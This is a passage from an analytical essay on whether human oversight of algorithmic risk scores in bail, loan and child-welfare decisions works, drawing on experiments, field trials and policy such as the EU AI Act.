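The 2018 and 2019 experiments could not separate them either, because participants only predicted risks, and a decision also requires a judgment about values. A judge who is certain that a defendant has a 30% risk of missing court must still weigh that risk against the defendant's liberty, job and family. If a risk score makes judges give less weight to liberty, it changes the court's policy, even if every prediction becomes more accurate.

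Green and Chen tested for such a change with 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers. Some considered whether to detain defendants before trial. Others considered applications for government home improvement loans, which are meant to help people with low incomes who can't get affordable bank loans. In each setting, participants either saw a risk score or did not, and either predicted risks or made decisions. The score was a number and did not recommend a decision.

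Green and Chen had different people make the predictions and the decisions because estimating a risk could itself make someone think more about risk. They used the average prediction about each person as an estimate of the risk that the decision makers perceived. For decisions made with the score, they averaged predictions made with the score, and for decisions made without it, they averaged predictions made without it. They could then test whether people who saw the score decided differently at the same perceived risk. If the score only improved predictions, decisions at the same perceived risk should not differ.

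In the pretrial setting, the fitted relationships were:

without the score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60*x*

with the score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87*x*

Here *x* is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and the log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of detention to the probability of release. The second line is steeper, so detention depended more strongly on perceived risk when participants saw the score. The lines cross at a perceived risk of about 42%. Seeing the score reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and increased it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%.

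In the loans setting, participants who saw the score were more cautious at almost every level of risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, they rejected 18.8% of applicants, while participants who didn't see it rejected 8.7%. In the raw results, the score reduced the average predicted risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%.

Green and Chen then simulated the consequences. They compared a world in which the score changes only people's predictions with one in which it also changes how they weigh risk. The paper's headline figures, a 1.9% increase in racial disparity and an 8.3% reduction in government aid, are differences in percentage points:

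| Outcome | Score changes predictions only | Score also changes the weight of risk | Difference in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between black and white detention rates | 5.6 points | 7.5 points | +1.9 | +34% |
| Loan applications rejected | 14.9% | 23.2% | +8.3 | +56% |
| Loan applications approved | 85.1% | 76.8% | −8.3 | −10% |

Without any score, the simulated rejection rate was 22.2%, so introducing the score reduced lending by only one percentage point. Most of the 8.3 points come from loans that more accurate predictions should have added but didn't. In the pretrial setting, the change in how people weighed risk reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for black defendants, which widened the racial disparity.

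The results also depend on whether the people making decisions perceived the same risks as the people making predictions. The decision-makers may not have thought in percentages. Someone who rejects roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants will reject about as many after learning that everybody's risk is 14 points lower. Green and Chen's method would classify that person as more risk-averse, although they have only continued to reject the applicants they rank as riskiest.

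A similar problem affects the pretrial result. Without a score, people's views of a defendant probably vary widely around the average, which makes decisions look less closely tied to the average perceived risk. A shared score brings those views closer together and could make the relationship steeper even if nobody gives risk more weight. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the score made people more confident in their estimates. The experiment is good evidence that better predictions need not produce the expected decisions, but weaker evidence about what changed in people's reasoning.

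Real bail decisions in Kentucky provide evidence of the same distinction. A 2011 law added a recommendation without changing how defendants' risk levels were calculated, and Albright estimates that judges were already using those levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, a relative increase of 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges risk less blame for a release that goes wrong if they followed a recommendation.

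The advice in Kentucky made judges more lenient, whereas the score in the loans experiment made participants more cautious. Green and Chen worry that a score can change how people weigh risk against other values without any debate, but Kentucky's legislature chose its change openly. About 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation, whereas judges had previously released only 32% without money bail.

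## Whether the results undermine human oversight

Governments often defend a controversial algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green and Chen's experiments suggest an argument against this defence:

1. Policies allow algorithms in grave decisions on condition that a person can correct them.
2. Correcting an algorithm requires telling its good advice from its bad advice.
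3. Participants in the experiments could not do this reliably.
4. Professionals do no better.

If all four premises hold, a person's final say is not by itself a safeguard. Human oversight here means only a person's judgment when an algorithm gives a particular prediction or recommendation. The argument does not cover other controls, such as audits of the tool or a city council's vote on whether to buy it.

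### What policies require

The first premise describes policy fairly well. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals, and found three kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's data protection law (GDPR) | A token human role is enough to avoid the rule |
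| A person keeps discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's rules for federal agencies | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Human involvement must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines the term, and explanations and training do not reliably help |

The counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the documents concern US criminal justice tools or one county's child welfare tool. Green included these because they were controversial, and all ten documents emphasise discretion.

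In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and required a list of warnings to accompany the scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

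Green's charge of circularity goes too far. A score can be one factor among several and still decide a close case, and an appeal court can reasonably uphold a sentence if the disputed evidence made no difference to it. Green's other objection is stronger. The court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them, although there was little evidence that judges use their discretion this way.

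The EU's AI Act is more demanding. As adopted in 2024, its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, high-risk uses include credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. This use resembles the lending task in Green and Chen's experiments.

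As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This was partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Article 14 also concerns what people are able to do. Green observed that none of the 41 policies, including the 2021 draft of the Act, required anyone to test before deployment whether people could oversee the algorithm.

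### Two kinds of bad advice

The second premise is ambiguous because a risk score can be wrong in two ways. It may be based on a mistake that a careful reader of the file could find, such as a missing conviction or another person's record. It may also be a sound estimate followed by an unlikely outcome, which nobody can foresee.

In Green and Chen's experiments, the model worked as intended, and participants had almost no information that it lacked. Its errors were therefore mostly cases where an unlikely outcome occurred, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people would notice a broken model.

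Green gives a general reason for pessimism about human oversight, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. This is a serious problem if checking means making a better forecast, and a smaller one if it means comparing the score's inputs with the file.

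### Evidence about professionals

Green and Chen acknowledged that Mechanical Turk workers are not judges. Green recommends starting with quick experiments on laypeople and then testing practitioners.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, gives more reasons for caution. In its re-arrest experiment, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants spent less than ten seconds on most cases and often predicted re-arrest even when they thought its probability was well below 50%. Judges' decisions, unlike these predictions, depended partly on factors unrelated to the likelihood of re-arrest. A judge who departs from a risk score may therefore be pursuing another aim, good or bad, rather than misjudging the risk.

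Judges are not necessarily good forecasters either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges release defendants with a 75% risk of crime at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. It also notes that real case files are much noisier than the tidy profiles in experiments. A judge's additional information may therefore distract as well as help.

The best evidence that professionals can compensate for bad advice comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scored calls from 1 to 20 by the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. Staff decided which calls to investigate, but needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss those with the highest risk of removal. Faulty database queries entered zeros for some of the model's inputs,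 so some of the scores were wrong.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 calls to recalculate the scores that staff should have seen and compare them with the staff's decisions. Among calls shown a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated calls whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls. Staff investigated 66% of all calls flagged for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

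Staff could see the correct records in a separate system and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that both facts helped. The same pattern could appear if staff gave the score little weight and judged from the file. They did not ignore the score altogether, since the investigation rate among calls that deserved a mandatory flag rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

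The corrections were also incomplete, since staff still investigated most of the calls flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that staff had compensated for individual errors without noticing it. Because the errors were in the inputs, the study doesn't show that staff can improve on a working model.

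Judges have often rejected algorithmic advice rather than deferring to it. Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges set aside most of the release recommendations introduced by the 2011 law. Green treats such overrides as harmful because they keep more people in jail, but the override rate alone doesn't show that they were mistakes. Some judges may have known something relevant, or disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to accept.

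Judges in Pennsylvania hardly used a sentencing risk assessment tool introduced in 2020. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it affecting a decision. If a defendant was low- or high-risk, the tool printed "Additional Information" on the sentencing form to suggest ordering a background report. It did not show judges a score. Many judges found the reports unhelpful or had settled habits about ordering them, and several did not know where on the form to look. The state sentencing commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

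### A randomised trial with a judge

The most direct test of whether advice improves a judge's decisions is a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial, in which a judge received the scores and a bail recommendation in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. The judge could release a defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes further information from the lawyers.

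Some of a judge's mistakes are impossible to observe. Suppose the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have returned to court on a signature bond. This is a false positive, but the decision itself prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, solved part of this problem. Because the advice was effectively assigned at random, defendants who would have returned on a signature bond should be equally common in both groups. Each of them received either a signature bond, which is a visible success, or cash bail, which is a hidden error. Therefore:

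change in false positives = (share correctly released without advice) − (share correctly released with advice)

In Imai and colleagues' preliminary data, 487 of 943 defendants (51.6%) in the group without advice received a signature bond and did not miss court, compared with 484 of 948 (51.1%) in the group with advice. The advice therefore increased false positives by about half a percentage point, a difference well within the range of chance.

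Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a slightly updated version of the data, covering 1,891 cases. They found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, measured by missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still departed from it in about a quarter of cases.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. They still concluded that it would have produced more false positives than the judge, and more errors overall when the outcome was new violent crime. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge required it in 25%. Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same inputs as the algorithm, was also harsher than the judge. In Green and Chen's experiments, by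 contrast, the algorithm outperformed people.

The judge may have outperformed the algorithm more through leniency than insight. Only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent crime, so someone who never required cash bail would make few errors on this measure. The algorithm's recommendation also depends partly on how much risk the county will accept, so its harshness is partly a policy choice rather than a prediction error.

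Ben-Michael and colleagues checked whether their comparison depended on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. For missed hearings, the data clearly favoured the judge only if an unnecessary demand for cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond. The data did not clearly favour the algorithm at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. These are interim results about a single judge, which the researchers present as an illustration of their method.

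### What a better evaluation would need

Alternating between cases with and without advice may also change how a judge uses it. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that judges try to be consistent, so a judge who sees scores in only half of cases may ignore them throughout. If a judge started following scores only after seeing them in more than 60% of cases, a trial that provided them in 50% would find no effect, even though the judge would follow them if the court used the tool in every case.

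Raji and Liu describe two further ways in which a trial's design could affect its result. Judges may stop responding to a tool's advice if it labels too many defendants high-risk, or if they see it make too many mistakes. A trial could address this, as some in other fields do, by randomly assigning judges to receive advice in different proportions of their cases, and then randomising which cases receive it. This design requires many judges, and the Dane County trial had only one.

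Payment poses a similar problem in online experiments. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowdworkers. Of the 88 that described the components of their payment, 41 mentioned a base payment but no bonus, and researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amount. Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers match incentives to the behaviour they want to study and publish their reasons in a standard format.

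Green and Chen paid participants for accuracy, but their bonus treated overestimates and underestimates alike. Judges have more reason to avoid underestimating risk, because a released defendant who commits a crime may cause a scandal, whereas nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Larger bonuses for accurate predictions would not reproduce that pressure.

The claim that professionals do no better than lay participants is therefore too strong. Hotline staff compensated for many wrong scores, and the Dane County judge required less unnecessary cash bail than the algorithm would have. But the argument does not depend on that claim. If professionals correct errors only when they have independent information and the time and authority to use it, a law that gives them only the final say does not ensure that they will correct errors.

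### Three failures and their remedies

Oversight can fail because people follow bad advice. Green cites research on London police, who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. The Allegheny case suggests giving staff access to the original records and experience making decisions without the tool. It also suggests monitoring the software separately, since staff can work around a fault without discovering it.

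People can also reject good advice. Judges in Pennsylvania did so for organisational reasons, so a more accurate model would not have helped. The commission needed to find out which decisions judges wanted help with, and then tell them that the tool existed. Where judges understand the advice but resist it, a legislature can make it the default and require judges to give reasons for departing from it, as Kentucky did. However, this pressure also makes it harder for judges to reject bad advice.

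In other cases, a person takes the blame for a system they do not control. Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. Green recounts that the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", despite having said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the technology. Training them better would leave the people who chose it unaccountable.

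### Institutional oversight

Green proposes requiring agencies to publish a written justification before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. An agency would have to show that the use shouldn't be banned outright, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is accurate, fair and transparent enough for the stakes. If the agency is relying on human oversight, it would also need experimental evidence that people can provide that oversight, and a plan to monitor them after adoption.

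The public or an elected body would then review the justification and could refuse approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their proposals for public comment, as US agencies already do with new regulations.

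One objection is that good evidence is slow and expensive to gather. The Dane County trial assigned cases for about 30 months and planned two years of follow-up, and the 2024 analysis still used interim data. Laboratory tests are quicker, but their relevance to real decisions is disputed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, already considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and argues that the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time without fixing this.

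Delaying an algorithm that would have helped also does harm. Green's proposal requires the agency to justify the new tool but not the unaided decisions the tool would replace, which may be inconsistent or biased. Green rightly replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean keeping the status quo, because other reforms are available, but those reforms would not face the same burden of proof.

Public review has weaknesses too. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission received more than 100 testimonies between 2017 and 2019, most of them strongly opposed to its tool. According to Pruss, the commission removed the most controversial features, including the visible risk score, but still adopted the tool because the law required one. The remaining tool was of little use to judges. A power to refuse approval, as Green proposes, could have prevented its adoption. But a vote measures public support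 for a tool, not whether judges will notice its errors.

Others would defend individual discretion even if it makes predictions less accurate. One Pennsylvania judge told Pruss they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", and several judges wanted to consider personal circumstances that no score includes. Green agrees with much of this, and would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion to people unless rigorous research shows that an algorithm helps. This is a reason to let people decide, but it doesn't show that they can check an algorithm.
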